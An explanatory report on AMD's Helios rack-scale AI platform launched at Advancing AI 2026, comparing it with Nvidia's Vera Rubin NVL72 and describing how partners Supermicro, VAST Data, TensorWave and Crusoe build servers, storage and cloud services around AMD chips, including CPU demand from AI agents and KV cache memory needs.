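# AMD's partners at Advancing AI 2026: full-stack AI infrastructure around Helios, and the Robotics Partner Network

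## What AMD and its partners presented in July 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) designs processors for personal computers, servers and the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. At its Advancing AI conference in San Francisco on 22 and 23 July 2026, it launched Helios, its first rack-scale system. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of processors designed, cabled, cooled and sold as one computer. In its launch release, AMD (2026) described Helios as already in production. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, Nvidia, the market leader in AI chips, had a head start of about two years in rack-scale systems.

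To be useful, a rack of processors needs a building with enough electricity, pipes to carry heat away, storage fast enough to keep up, and software. The industry calls all of this, working as one system, full-stack AI infrastructure. Supermicro, VAST Data, TensorWave and Crusoe supply parts of it, and they described their roles in interviews published on the day of AMD's keynote. AMD also opened a partner network for robotics.

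### Why AI hardware now comes by the rack

GPUs, originally graphics processors, do most of an AI model's arithmetic, and CPUs run ordinary programs and coordinate the work. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word fragment. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. During inference, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with each GPU, has to hold both the model, which is a very long list of numbers, and the KV cache. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model can continue a text without recomputing what came before. It grows with every extra user and every extra page of text.

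A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, more than the 432 gigabytes AMD's newest GPU holds. The model therefore has to spread over several GPUs, which must exchange partial results for every token, so the links between the chips start to matter as much as the chips. Mixture-of-experts models add to the traffic because they send each token to a few specialised sub-networks out of many, and those sub-networks sit on different GPUs. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, for two generations Nvidia's NVLink was the only GPU fabric that gave top performance on such models when they were spread across many GPUs.

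AMD connects its current MI355X GPUs in groups of eight and its new MI455X GPUs in groups of 72, Ted Marena, a director of market development at AMD, explained in SiliconANGLE's *Full-stack AI competition shifts from components to platforms* (2026). Data moves more slowly outside a group. In Helios, the links inside the rack carry about six times as much data as the network that leaves it. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026), companies generally build rack-scale systems because AI workloads have outgrown the single server in both processing power and memory.

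AMD sells Helios whole rather than as parts mostly because it is hard to assemble. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data centre GPU business, argued in SiliconANGLE's *Data center GPUs accelerate rack scale AI workloads* (2026) that AMD had to become a systems company to deliver Helios. The work includes designing the rack with customers and making sure every component arrives in the right place and quantity. AMD gained much of that skill by buying the networking firm Pensando in 2022 and later the server builder ZT Systems.

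### From the power line to the application

Electricity and buildings form the bottom of the stack. One Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, according to StorageReview, so one gigawatt would be enough for about 4,000 racks, though some of a site's power never reaches them. Crusoe develops power and data centres for AI. It also rents out the computers inside them through Crusoe Cloud, so it also belongs near the top of the stack.

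Supermicro supplies the next layer, the physical machines. It is an OEM, a company that builds and sells finished servers or racks using another firm's chips. Its Data Center Building Block Solutions (DCBBS) are a modular range of servers, racks, cooling, power equipment and services. Customers can buy one piece or most of a data centre.

AMD supplies the processors, the network cards and ROCm, its open software for programming GPUs. Nvidia's counterpart to ROCm, CUDA, has a larger base of existing programs. VAST Data supplies storage software that keeps data flowing to the GPUs, and the version described in the July interviews runs on Supermicro servers with AMD CPUs. John Mao, who heads business development at VAST, told SiliconANGLE that storage needs constant rebalancing, because relieving the solid-state drives makes the network the bottleneck, and relieving the network shifts the bottleneck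 back to the drives.

The layer above the hardware consists of companies that rent it out. TensorWave and Crusoe are neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI, and TensorWave uses only AMD GPUs. TensorWave also reaches into the application layer with ScalarLM, an open-source platform for training, fine-tuning and serving language models. According to SiliconANGLE, ScalarLM runs on AMD and Nvidia processors without code changes. Customers are responsible for the applications, such as chatbots or fraud detectors.

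### What is inside Helios

The Helios rack holds 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs and 18 EPYC "Venice" CPUs in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. Venice is AMD's sixth-generation server CPU and also goes into ordinary servers. Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, for a total of about 31 terabytes that all 72 GPUs can address as one pool. According to Techzine's *Helios* (2026), one rack can serve several copies of a frontier model, or more than a hundred models of around 70 billion parameters.

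Three networks run through every tray, and StorageReview describes each in detail.

The scale-up network joins the GPUs inside the rack. Six switch trays sit between two banks of compute trays, and each switch tray contains two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips, Ethernet switches that large data centres also buy for other purposes. Each GPU has three links to each of the twelve switches, for a total of 36 links at 400 gigabits per second each, or 3.6 terabytes per second counting both directions. The links carry UALink over Ethernet, an open protocol that lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. Because no GPU depends on any single switch, a switch failure slows the rack without stopping it. In a technical post on the design, AMD puts the loss of bandwidth at about 8% if one switch fails and 17% if a whole switch tray fails.

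The scale-out network joins racks into clusters. Each GPU has three dedicated 800-gigabit-per-second network cards, and the rack can exchange 43 terabytes per second with other racks over standard Ethernet. The front-end network connects Helios to the rest of the data centre through one 400-gigabit card per tray. That card can also move KV cache that no longer fits in HBM to ordinary memory or storage, and stream it back when needed.

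The Helios rack is too dense to cool with air alone. Roughly 385 litres of coolant pass through it every minute, StorageReview reports, and by AMD's figures the liquid captures about 89% of the heat. The room has to absorb the remaining 25 kilowatts or so. The rack is 1.2 metres wide and uses Open Rack Wide, a format that Meta and AMD developed through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for open hardware designs. Companies have built their server rooms around 19-inch racks for decades, according to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*, so an enterprise cannot simply install a Helios in a free rack space.

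In the software stack, ROCm and its libraries run the GPUs and support common AI frameworks such as PyTorch. A fabric manager sets up the scale-up network, reroutes traffic around failures and can divide the rack into isolated "virtual pods" for different tenants. Another program monitors power, temperature and leaks. The rack also works with Kubernetes and Slurm, the usual tools for scheduling jobs across many machines.

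AMD's product page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, describes Helios as a reference design, not a product for sale. AMD supplies the chips and the design, and other companies build the racks under their own brands. Those companies can change many parts of the design, including the CPU model and the number of network cards, so the rack a customer receives may differ from the one described above.

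### Helios against Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72

AMD compares Helios with the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia has changed its figures since July, which changes the comparison. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the revision at the end of October, and *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, listed the old and new numbers.

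| Per rack | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72, July 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| HBM capacity | 31 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,680 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Links inside the rack | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network leaving the rack | 43 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 compute | 2.9 exaflops | 2.52 dense, 3.6 sparse | 2.52 dense, 3.6 sparse |

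Memory is AMD's firmest advantage. Helios has 50% more of it by any method of counting, and Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, calls this the most defensible of AMD's claims, since the room left for the KV cache limits how many users a rack can serve at once and how long their texts can be. In its July announcement AMD (2026) claimed only 6% more memory bandwidth. On Nvidia's revised figures the gap is about 20%, and a tie on the links inside the rack has become a lead of similar size. AMD's advantage in traffic between racks has shrunk, from 50% to about a third. (AMD's own memory bandwidth had moved the other way before launch. ServeTheHome puts the shipping figure about 21% above the original plan, and some coverage still gives the lower one.)

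AMD's and Nvidia's compute figures seem to contradict each other. AMD claims 15% more peak performance than Nvidia at FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and is now common for inference. TechRadar accepted that claim for a single GPU but noted that a Helios rack has 2.9 exaflops (2.9 billion billion operations per second), while Nvidia advertises 3.6 exaflops for its rack.

AMD leads Nvidia per GPU but trails per rack because the two comparisons use different Nvidia figures. Both racks contain 72 GPUs, so the percentage gap should otherwise be the same. Nvidia's specifications list 35 petaflops per GPU "dense" and 50 "sparse". AMD's footnotes show that it used the dense figure, while Nvidia's advertised 3.6 exaflops per rack is sparse. AMD's 40.3 petaflops per GPU and 2.9 exaflops per rack are 15% above Nvidia's dense figures of 35 petaflops and 2.52 exaflops, and about a fifth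 below its sparse ones. TechRadar looked for the explanation in whether AMD had counted Nvidia's individual dies or its two-die packages, but the footnotes make that unnecessary.

Whether the dense or sparse figure is fairer depends on how well sparsity works. A dense calculation multiplies every number, while a sparse one skips values close to zero, which are assumed to have little effect on the answer. This lets the chip get through more in the same time. Nvidia claimed in a talk at the Hot Chips conference, according to ServeTheHome, that most models need no changes to use sparsity. If that holds on real workloads, the sparse figure is more than marketing. Burke expected the vendors to argue about this for a year without addressing each other's points.

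There are two further reasons not to rely on the 15% figure. First, the companies use different four-bit formats. Nvidia's applies a finer scaling factor to every 16 numbers, while the basic version of AMD's applies a coarser one to every 32, so StorageReview reckons that each Nvidia operation does more work. Second, chips fall well short of their peak ratings in practice. AMD reported at the conference that it had measured about 20 petaflops of FP4 on an MI455X, roughly half the rated peak, using the matrix shape that suits the chip best. Nvidia's chip may also fall well short of its rating, and only a comparison of tokens per second at equal accuracy would settle much.

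The designs also differ in ways that the totals don't show. In Helios, the network cards attach directly to the GPUs. StorageReview, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that traffic between racks in Vera Rubin has to pass through the CPU first. Nvidia's link between CPU and GPU is faster, with one CPU serving two GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second, while AMD offers 256 gigabytes per second to each GPU. Nvidia's GPUs can also pull data from drives attached to the network card without involving the CPU, which AMD's MI455X cannot do. AMD's layout should suit jobs that mostly move data between GPUs, and Nvidia's should suit jobs that stream a lot from disk.

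All of these details are specifications. Burke noted that neither rack had public third-party benchmarks in July, and AMD based its headline claim of up to 30% more tokens per dollar on its own estimates.

### Where the partners spoke, and about what

The four partners appeared together in "Beyond the GPU: The Full-Stack Fight for Enterprise AI", an interview series released on 23 July by theCUBE, the video studio of the technology publisher SiliconANGLE Media. theCUBE billed it as a three-part programme hosted by the company's co-founder, Dave Vellante. The guests were three people from Supermicro, three from AMD and one each from VAST Data, TensorWave and Crusoe.

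Supermicro sponsored the coverage. SiliconANGLE's *‘Beyond the GPU’ video series* (2026), a preview from two days earlier, disclosed that theCUBE was a paid media partner for the series and stated that sponsors had no editorial control. That may well be true, but every guest represented a company with something to sell, and several of these companies sell to one another. Umair Piracha, who manages Crusoe Cloud's supply chain, praised Supermicro's machines as upgradeable in a series that Supermicro was paying for. The interviews are good evidence of what these companies offer and how they think about it, but weak evidence of how well any of it performs.

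The same companies also sponsored the conference. AMD's sponsor page lists Supermicro and TensorWave in the "Visionary" tier, Crusoe under "Innovator" and VAST Data under "Catalyst". Some of them also gave sessions or interviews there. Their ties to AMD are not exclusive. For example, a month before the series, Supermicro introduced a DCBBS design for up to 1,152 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

AMD's launch release names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, HUMAIN, TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale as companies choosing the Helios rack. Crusoe is not named, but the list ends with "and others", so it may still be an adopter. The release separately lists Supermicro, Bull, HPE and Lenovo as OEMs that will sell Helios systems, and Sanmina and Wiwynn as infrastructure partners. VAST Data, a storage software company, is not listed as an adopter or an OEM. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale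 Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) describes VAST Data's role as fitting its data platform to AMD's GPUs and racks. The companies that had chosen Helios did not necessarily have racks running in July, and OpenAI expected its own only from the fourth quarter.

Much of what the partners showed runs on AMD products other than Helios. The storage system that VAST Data, Supermicro and AMD discussed combines EPYC CPUs with Supermicro's H14 servers and does not need Helios. Supermicro's Vik Malyala talked about fitting Venice into ordinary one- and two-unit servers and denser liquid-cooled models. Marena was referring to the MI355X in groups of eight when he spoke of AMD's current state of the art for neoclouds. AMD's July range also included GPUs for buyers who do not want a 245-kilowatt cabinet, such as the MI440X, which comes eight to a server for a company's own premises,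 and the MI350P, a card that fits into existing servers.

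## Supermicro and the building of AMD racks and servers

AMD designs the Helios rack, and companies such as Supermicro build it. Supermicro's customers get AMD's chips in a layout that AMD has largely settled, and they pay Supermicro to assemble the rack and get it running in a particular building. Much of this work is physical and repetitive, and a mistake can leave the rack's 72 expensive GPUs idle.

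### From AMD's design to a working rack

Building starts with the trays, which the builder fits with processors, network cards and cold plates, the metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips. Before volume production, a manufacturer has to make early units and find the faults, and AMD chose Sanmina for this. AMD had acquired factories and engineers when it bought ZT Systems, and it sold the factories to Sanmina in October 2025. If AMD had kept them, it would have been competing with the server makers that buy its chips. AMD also made Sanmina a preferred manufacturer for new rack products, but kept ZT's designers and the teams that help cloud customers get their systems running (AMD, 2025).

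Each GPU has 36 links to the rack's switches, for a total of 2,592 per rack. AMD's design gathers the cables into a cartridge at the back of the rack. When a technician slides in a tray, its connectors engage, so no one has to plug them in from behind.

The builder also installs the coolant pipes and checks them for leaks. According to insideHPC's *AMD Showcases ‘Helios’ Rack-Scale Platform on the OCP Open Rack Wide Spec* (2025), Helios has quick-disconnect couplings and a double-width layout that makes it easier to service. Such couplings let a technician remove one tray without draining the rest.

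The building has to supply power and chilled liquid to the rack. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, has published a reference design for Helios that covers electrical distribution and cooling. According to Data Center Frontier, the design is for 246-kilowatt racks in clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, which would be enough for about 42 racks.

AMI, a firmware specialist, supplies the low-level software that starts each machine in Helios and monitors its hardware. It also supplies a program for managing the whole rack. In AMD's *Advancing AI 2026*, a collection of partner statements, AMI's chief executive, Sanjoy Maity, called the package fully validated and ready for production.

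Once the rack is assembled, the builder runs it under load in the factory, where a loose connector or a weak pump is much easier to fix than in a customer's server room. The industry calls a fully assembled rack "level 11", or L11, and a single finished server L10. The builder or its contractors then ship the rack, connect it to the building's power and coolant, and repair it for as long as the customer has a service contract.

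Supermicro (2026) lists design, manufacturing, liquid cooling, networking, software and support among its contributions to AI infrastructure, but doesn't specify which of these it provides for Helios. A buyer would want to know whether Supermicro makes the trays itself or buys them finished, and which company is responsible when AMI's firmware and an AMD network card don't work together.

### Supermicro's Helios and its building blocks

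Supermicro first showed its version of Helios at Computex, the trade fair in Taipei, before AMD's conference. It has the same components as AMD's design. Converge Digest's *Supermicro Showcases AMD Helios Rack-Scale AI Platform* lists the intended buyers as cloud providers, hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), neoclouds and enterprises building large clusters. In July Supermicro said it was "collaborating with AMD to deliver" the system, but gave no price, power draw or shipping date.

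At the conference, Supermicro put more weight on DCBBS, its modular range. AMD's listing for Supermicro's 45-minute session on 22 July, *Build for What's Next in AI with Supermicro* (2026), describes DCBBS as an approach developed with AMD. This gives AMD generous credit, since Supermicro sells the same blocks with Nvidia's chips. DCBBS is meant to standardise parts across many products, so that a customer gets the same components whether ordering a server, a filled rack or a cluster.

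The published details of how this works for AMD GPUs cover the current generation, not Helios. *Architecting Scalable Inference on AMD AI Platforms* (2026), a May brief, describes complete racks that Supermicro offers with a fixed parts list, including servers, switches, cables and cooling. Every server holds eight GPUs. The rack totals below are based on Supermicro's product codes, which give the number of servers per rack.

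| Server | Cooling | Rack height | GPUs per rack | Cluster sizes, in GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8U, MI350X | Air | 48U | 32 | 32, 128, 512 |
| 10U, MI350X or MI355X | Air | 48U | 32 | 32, 128, 512 |
| 4U, MI355X | Liquid | 48U | 64 | 32, 256, 512 |
| 4U, MI355X | Liquid | 52U | 96 | 64, 384, 1,024 |

(A "U" is the standard unit of rack height, about 4.4 centimetres. Supermicro gives both GPU models for the 10U server in different places.)

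Liquid cooling triples the number of GPUs in a rack, mostly because a server without large fans and heat sinks can be half as tall or less. The densest liquid-cooled rack holds more GPUs than a Helios rack, but connects them tightly only in groups of eight. Each liquid-cooled server has four 6.6-kilowatt power supplies, including spare capacity in case one fails, and the 10U air-cooled model has six of the same size. Supermicro doesn't give the power draw of a whole rack.

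In a sales document, Supermicro claims that its liquid cooling cuts power consumption by up to 40%, floor space by up to 60% and total cost of ownership by up to 20%. The press release that Supermicro cites for the power and cost figures presents them as aims.

The evidence on speed is better. It comes from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks that the consortium MLCommons runs and publishes. In the April 2026 round, an eight-GPU Supermicro server with MI355X chips produced 100,282 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B, an older open model from Meta. By Supermicro's account, the MI355X reached 97% of the speed of Nvidia's previous-generation B200 in the test that simulates a server under steady load, matched it in the offline test and was 19% faster in the interactive one. Supermicro's results were within 4% of AMD's own, but so were those of eight other AMD partners. The benchmark is therefore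 a good reason to trust the hardware, but not a reason to choose Supermicro over those partners.

### Venice in ordinary servers

Most of the products Supermicro launched on 23 July were H15 servers, which are built for Venice CPUs. They don't need a Helios rack, and most don't need a GPU. They range from standard machines one or two rack units high to much denser designs.

The standard machines include Hyper, a two-processor server for business applications, virtual machines and inference, and CloudDC, which takes one or two processors. According to StorageReview's *Supermicro H15 Servers Pair 6th Gen EPYC With MI350P GPU Systems*, CloudDC follows an Open Compute Project standard for server parts, so owners can combine it with components from other makers. GrandTwin fits four separate servers into two rack units.

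FlexTwin goes much further, fitting two liquid-cooled servers with two CPUs each into a slot one rack unit (about 4.4 cm) high. SuperBlade holds ten removable servers, or blades, with up to 20 CPUs in total. Its cabinet is eight units high and has a built-in network switch and a choice of air or liquid cooling. FlexTwin would fit 32 CPUs into roughly the same height, but SuperBlade can also take GPUs and can be installed in a room without liquid cooling.

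Supermicro promised to exhibit a rack of FlexTwins at the conference with 168 CPUs and 43,008 cores, the individual processing units within a CPU. The version of the announcement on Supermicro's investor site instead describes 96 CPUs in a shorter rack. A 256-core Venice CPU draws 600 watts, according to GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform*, so 168 of them would need about 100 kilowatts, not counting memory, drives or network cards. That is less than half the power a Helios rack needs, but far more than air cooling usually handles in one rack.

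Supermicro's main claim for the range is that it delivers 1.7 times the performance of the previous generation. The figure comes from AMD's results on SPECint, a standard test of general computing, so it measures the CPU's performance and would apply equally to a Dell server with the same CPU. The range launched in July, but Penny Tseng of AMD told SiliconANGLE that Venice, the company's first CPU with PCIe 6, a faster connection to drives and GPUs, would reach the market around November.

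### Why AI agents need more CPUs

AMD expects much of the demand for Venice to come from AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using other software along the way. According to AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), GPUs do nearly all the work when someone asks a chatbot a question, and one CPU can keep four to eight GPUs busy. An agent asked to correct a customer's bill, for example, might search a database, check that it has permission to change the record, run a calculation and pass the result back to the model, which decides what to do next. Only the model runs on GPUs. The other steps run on CPUs, and if there aren't enough CPUs, the GPUs sit idle.

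Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, forecast in May that the present ratio of four or five GPUs per CPU would move towards one to one, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1* (2026). TweakTown's *AMD CEO Lisa Su backs CPUs in Agentic AI debate* quotes her telling an analyst that the old ratio was four or eight GPUs to one CPU. She said the ratio was very hard to predict exactly, but she could imagine CPUs outnumbering GPUs if companies ran enough agents.

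Helios has 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs, a ratio of four to one. This is compatible with her forecast, because AMD doesn't expect the extra CPUs to go into GPU racks. The 18 CPUs in a Helios are hosts that feed the GPUs, and AMD wants customers to buy separate racks of CPUs for agents. AMD has different versions of Venice for the two jobs. Converge Digest lists a fast 96-core model for GPU hosts and a 256-core model for agent "sandboxes", isolated environments in which agents run code and use tools.

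A customer would need 54 more CPUs outside the rack to match the number of GPUs in one Helios. If the added CPUs had 256 cores each and the host CPUs had 96, the number of CPUs per GPU would rise fourfold, but the number of CPU cores per GPU would rise ninefold, from 24 to 216. The added CPUs would draw about 32 kilowatts at full load, roughly a seventh of what the Helios rack uses. Most of the electricity would therefore still go to the GPUs, and a data centre planned around Helios would not need a completely different power supply.

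AMD has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells both kinds of chip. In May it predicted that server CPU sales across the industry would exceed $120 billion a year by 2030. By late July it had raised that forecast to more than $200 billion, according to Burke (2026) in *AMD Advancing AI 2026*.

Independent analysts broadly agree that AI systems will use more CPUs per accelerator. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, that the industry already expects a shift from 16 accelerators per CPU to four and eventually to one. Kanishka Chauhan of Gartner was less enthusiastic, pointing out that CPUs already do much of the coordinating work around inference. In SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Lisa Su’s keynote at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala agreed that agents are reviving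 demand for CPUs but noted that AMD is competing with Intel and the makers of Arm-based processors for the same customers.

The one-to-one figure is also an average over different kinds of work. An agent that mostly writes long reports will use GPUs heavily and CPUs very little, while one that compiles and tests software may do the opposite. A company would do better to measure its own agents' usage than to order hardware by that ratio.

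### Helion, a rack for agents

In October 2026, at the Open Compute Project's annual summit, AMD presented Helion, a rack design built around this argument. Like Helios, it is a blueprint for other companies to build from. *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) describes two examples. The first contains only CPUs, with up to 32,768 cores, and is for hyperscalers that run their models on separate GPU racks. The second is for enterprises and combines Venice servers with MI350P GPU cards. Thomas says it holds up to 16 cards and that Helion includes a "token router", which sends an agent's requests either to open models in the rack or to larger ones in the cloud.

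The CPU-only version works out at 128 of the 256-core chips, enough to bring two Helios racks to parity with some left over. It is less dense than the 168-CPU FlexTwin rack that Supermicro advertised in July. Supermicro was promoting dense CPU racks before AMD named the concept, and its engineers presumably don't need the blueprint to build one. Helion is more likely to be useful as a common specification, which AMD plans to contribute to the Open Compute Project so that any company can use it.

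Helion is about 24 inches wide, half the width of Helios and the same format that Nvidia uses for its NVL72 racks, according to Killian (2026) in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*. AMD says that Helion lets customers run agents in the infrastructure they already have. That may be true of the air-cooled enterprise version, but it is harder to believe of the CPU-only rack, whose processors alone could draw 77 kilowatts and whose frame is still wider than the 19-inch racks in most server rooms. Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, said that AMD's slides left out power and cooling, and warned that the rack could be too much for traditional data centres.

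Moving agents into their own racks also adds network traffic, since every step of a task may cross between CPU and GPU. Analysts told Thomas that the separation could keep GPUs busier, but the network it requires might complicate installation and reduce the savings. AMD advertises up to 102 terabits per second for Helion but doesn't explain how it calculated the number.

AMD planned to have the first configurations available in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* put shipping in 2027. Both dates could be right if makers start taking orders well before they deliver.

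### Why buy from Supermicro?

HPE, Lenovo and Bull also sell Helios, and many more companies have Venice servers. AMD published statements from partners including Dell, ASUS, MSI, Lenovo and HPE. Lenovo uses its own Neptune liquid cooling in a new Venice system, and Dell promises systems ranging from air-cooled servers to liquid-cooled racks. An AMD release on its Helios work with HPE also covers Herder, a supercomputer HPE is building for the German computing centre HLRS, due for delivery in the second half of 2027.

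Supermicro also works with AMD's rivals and has no special loyalty to AMD. It promotes AI data centres with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on its website and lends out test servers with Intel processors. This helps customers, because a company that runs Nvidia racks today can add AMD ones from the same supplier, with the same cooling and service contract. Supermicro can also compare the chips honestly if it wants to, which AMD cannot. Whether Supermicro's salespeople do so probably depends on which chips they have in stock.

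Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, emphasises its worldwide service staff and American supply chain. Those may matter to a bank or a government agency, though its rivals have service staff too. Its broad catalogue is more distinctive, because one order can cover FlexTwins for agents, GPU servers, storage, racks and the cooling equipment that joins them. A customer who needs only a few Venice servers gains little from this, and a hyperscaler can adapt AMD's blueprint itself, as AMD's brief suggests. The customers with most to gain are neoclouds and large companies that want a whole cluster but don't have a team to design one.

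JumpStart is a free programme that gives customers remote access to Supermicro's machines. A company can use it to run its own models on AMD's current GPUs before buying anything, and the results would be more informative than any of the percentages in the brochures.

### Orders and shortages

Supermicro had a backlog of $60 billion in July 2026. In SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure demands configurable rack scale compute* (2026), Vik Malyala, Supermicro's chief business officer, said the demand came from banks and other enterprises as well as from companies training large models. He gave no breakdown by chip supplier, so the figure doesn't show how many AMD racks customers have ordered. A backlog measures undelivered orders, so it can grow because parts are late as well as because new orders come in.

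Parts were in short supply in 2026. Malyala said supply was tighter than ever, especially of memory, and that Supermicro was negotiating directly with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix for its share. The company used to ship some systems in nine or ten days but had begun telling customers that this was no longer possible. Two months earlier, its brief on AMD racks had promised deployment "in weeks, not months". The shortage went beyond memory. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, found prices rising for CPUs, GPUs, flash storage, network switches and optical parts because demand for AI computing exceeded supply. Companies that sell complete racks are especially exposed to shortages because one missing component can delay a whole rack of finished trays.

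The supply of Helios racks also depends on how many MI455X chips AMD can provide, and to whom. A company that orders five racks from Supermicro will be waiting for the same chips as much larger buyers. Burke expected shipments to begin at the end of September 2026. By then AMD had commitments from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for as much as 14 gigawatts of its hardware. OpenAI's share covers several generations of chips, but Anthropic's is for Helios. Anthropic's first gigawatt, due to start going in during the first half of 2027, would take about 4,000 racks.

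## VAST Data and the supply of data to GPUs

A GPU waiting for data costs its owner nearly as much as one that is working. VAST Data argues that its storage software gets more work out of GPUs the customer has already paid for, which is true of only some workloads.

### How GPUs end up waiting

During training, each GPU processes a batch of examples, and the next batch has to be in the GPU's memory by the time it finishes. The examples are often stored in huge numbers of small files, which most storage systems read more slowly than a few large ones. The GPUs exchange results after every step, so one GPU that gets its batch late delays the rest.

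A training run also has to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the training program's working data, so it can restart after a failure. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint is roughly a terabyte. If the GPUs stop during the save, they sit idle for 100 seconds with storage that accepts 10 gigabytes per second, or 10 seconds with storage ten times faster. With a checkpoint every half hour, the slower system wastes about 5% of the cluster's time. Many teams avoid most of this loss by copying the checkpoint to CPU memory and writing it to storage in the background, so they gain less from faster storage.

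During inference, a chatbot that answers from a company's documents has to find the relevant passages before the model can start. The KV cache often causes a longer delay, because the model has to process every token in the prompt to build the cache, a phase called prefill, before it can answer. If a user returns to a long conversation after a break, the server may have discarded the cache to make room for other users. It then has to rebuild the cache on the GPU or reload a saved copy. Agents constantly face this problem because each step adds a little text to a long, otherwise unchanged history.

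In a July statement that AMD published for its conference, John Mao of VAST said the industry was discovering that "inference is fundamentally a data problem". VAST sells data systems, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but there is a good technical case for it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) shows that a GPU has to read the model and the KV cache from HBM to generate each token, and that with long texts this reading takes far longer than the arithmetic.

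VAST's storage can't speed up text generation itself. Singh calculates that a GPU's PCIe 5 connection to the rest of its server is 125 times slower than the HBM on Nvidia's B200, and advises against ever reading the cache from remote storage while the model is generating text. Storage can help before the answer begins, which is why companies in this business advertise time to first token.

### Servers without data, drives without owners

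Most large storage systems divide their data among servers, each of which manages its own drives. A server that needs a file on another server's drives has to request it, and this coordination increases as the system grows.

VAST's design, which it calls Disaggregated Shared Everything (DASE), separates computing from the drives. According to VAST Data's white paper *VAST AI Operating System*, servers called CNodes run all the software and keep no data of their own. The flash drives sit in enclosures called DBoxes, which do little except pass data in and out. When a CNode starts, it connects to every drive in the system through NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use a remote drive almost as if it were inside the machine.

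To read a file, a CNode looks up the file's location in an index that all the CNodes share and fetches the data straight from the drives. If a CNode fails, another can take over, because the failed one stored no data. Customers can add CNodes for speed or DBoxes for capacity. VAST reports that customers who train models may have a dozen or more CNodes per DBox, while those who keep archives often have less than one.

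New data goes first to a buffer of fast, durable flash, where the software writes it to several drives before confirming the save. This suits checkpoints, when many GPUs write at once. Later, the software compresses the data and moves it to cheaper drives that store four bits in each cell. Those cells wear out about 100 times sooner than the original one-bit cells, so VAST writes to them in long, orderly stripes. A stripe can have up to 146 pieces of data and four of recovery information, so the system can survive four drive failures while using only about 2.7% of its capacity for recovery information.

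Lockwood, a VAST employee who publishes personal notes on the product, writes that it is "neither the fastest nor the cheapest, but it does both reasonably well". He also mentions a colleague's screenshot that shows one system sustaining about 9.7 terabytes per second for ten minutes.

The "operating system" in the product's name refers to what VAST has built on top of the storage. Its database holds ordinary tables as well as vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. In Lockwood's description of a component called InsightEngine, saving a document automatically triggers a small program that turns the text into vectors and adds them to the database. An application can then search for the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and give them to the model.

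The vectors keep the access permissions of the original documents, so an employee can't use a chatbot to read a file they couldn't open. That is hard to guarantee when a company copies its documents into a separate search system. VAST Data's *Inside the Next Release of the VAST AI OS* describes a new index for searching trillions of vectors. But according to Lockwood, InsightEngine creates its vectors with NIM, Nvidia's packaged inference software. A company that owns only AMD GPUs would need to find out what could create them instead.

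### The memory a thousand conversations need

The size of a KV cache follows from the design of the model. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its key-value heads. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 such heads. Each list has 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, therefore needs 43 gigabytes. VAST gives a range of 20 to 50 gigabytes for one user at about this length. A thousand such conversations need 43 terabytes, but the HBM in a Helios rack holds only 31.

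The rack would hold far fewer than the roughly 720 conversations this comparison suggests, because the model needs space too. If every GPU had its own copy of the model at two bytes per parameter, the copy would take 140 of the GPU's 432 gigabytes, leaving room for six conversations per GPU, or 432 conversations across the rack. Frick and Bates (2026), in *Introducing ROCm™ AMD Infinity Context*, put the cost of the previous generation of HBM at about $50 per gigabyte. At that price, one idle conversation would occupy more than $2,000 worth of memory.

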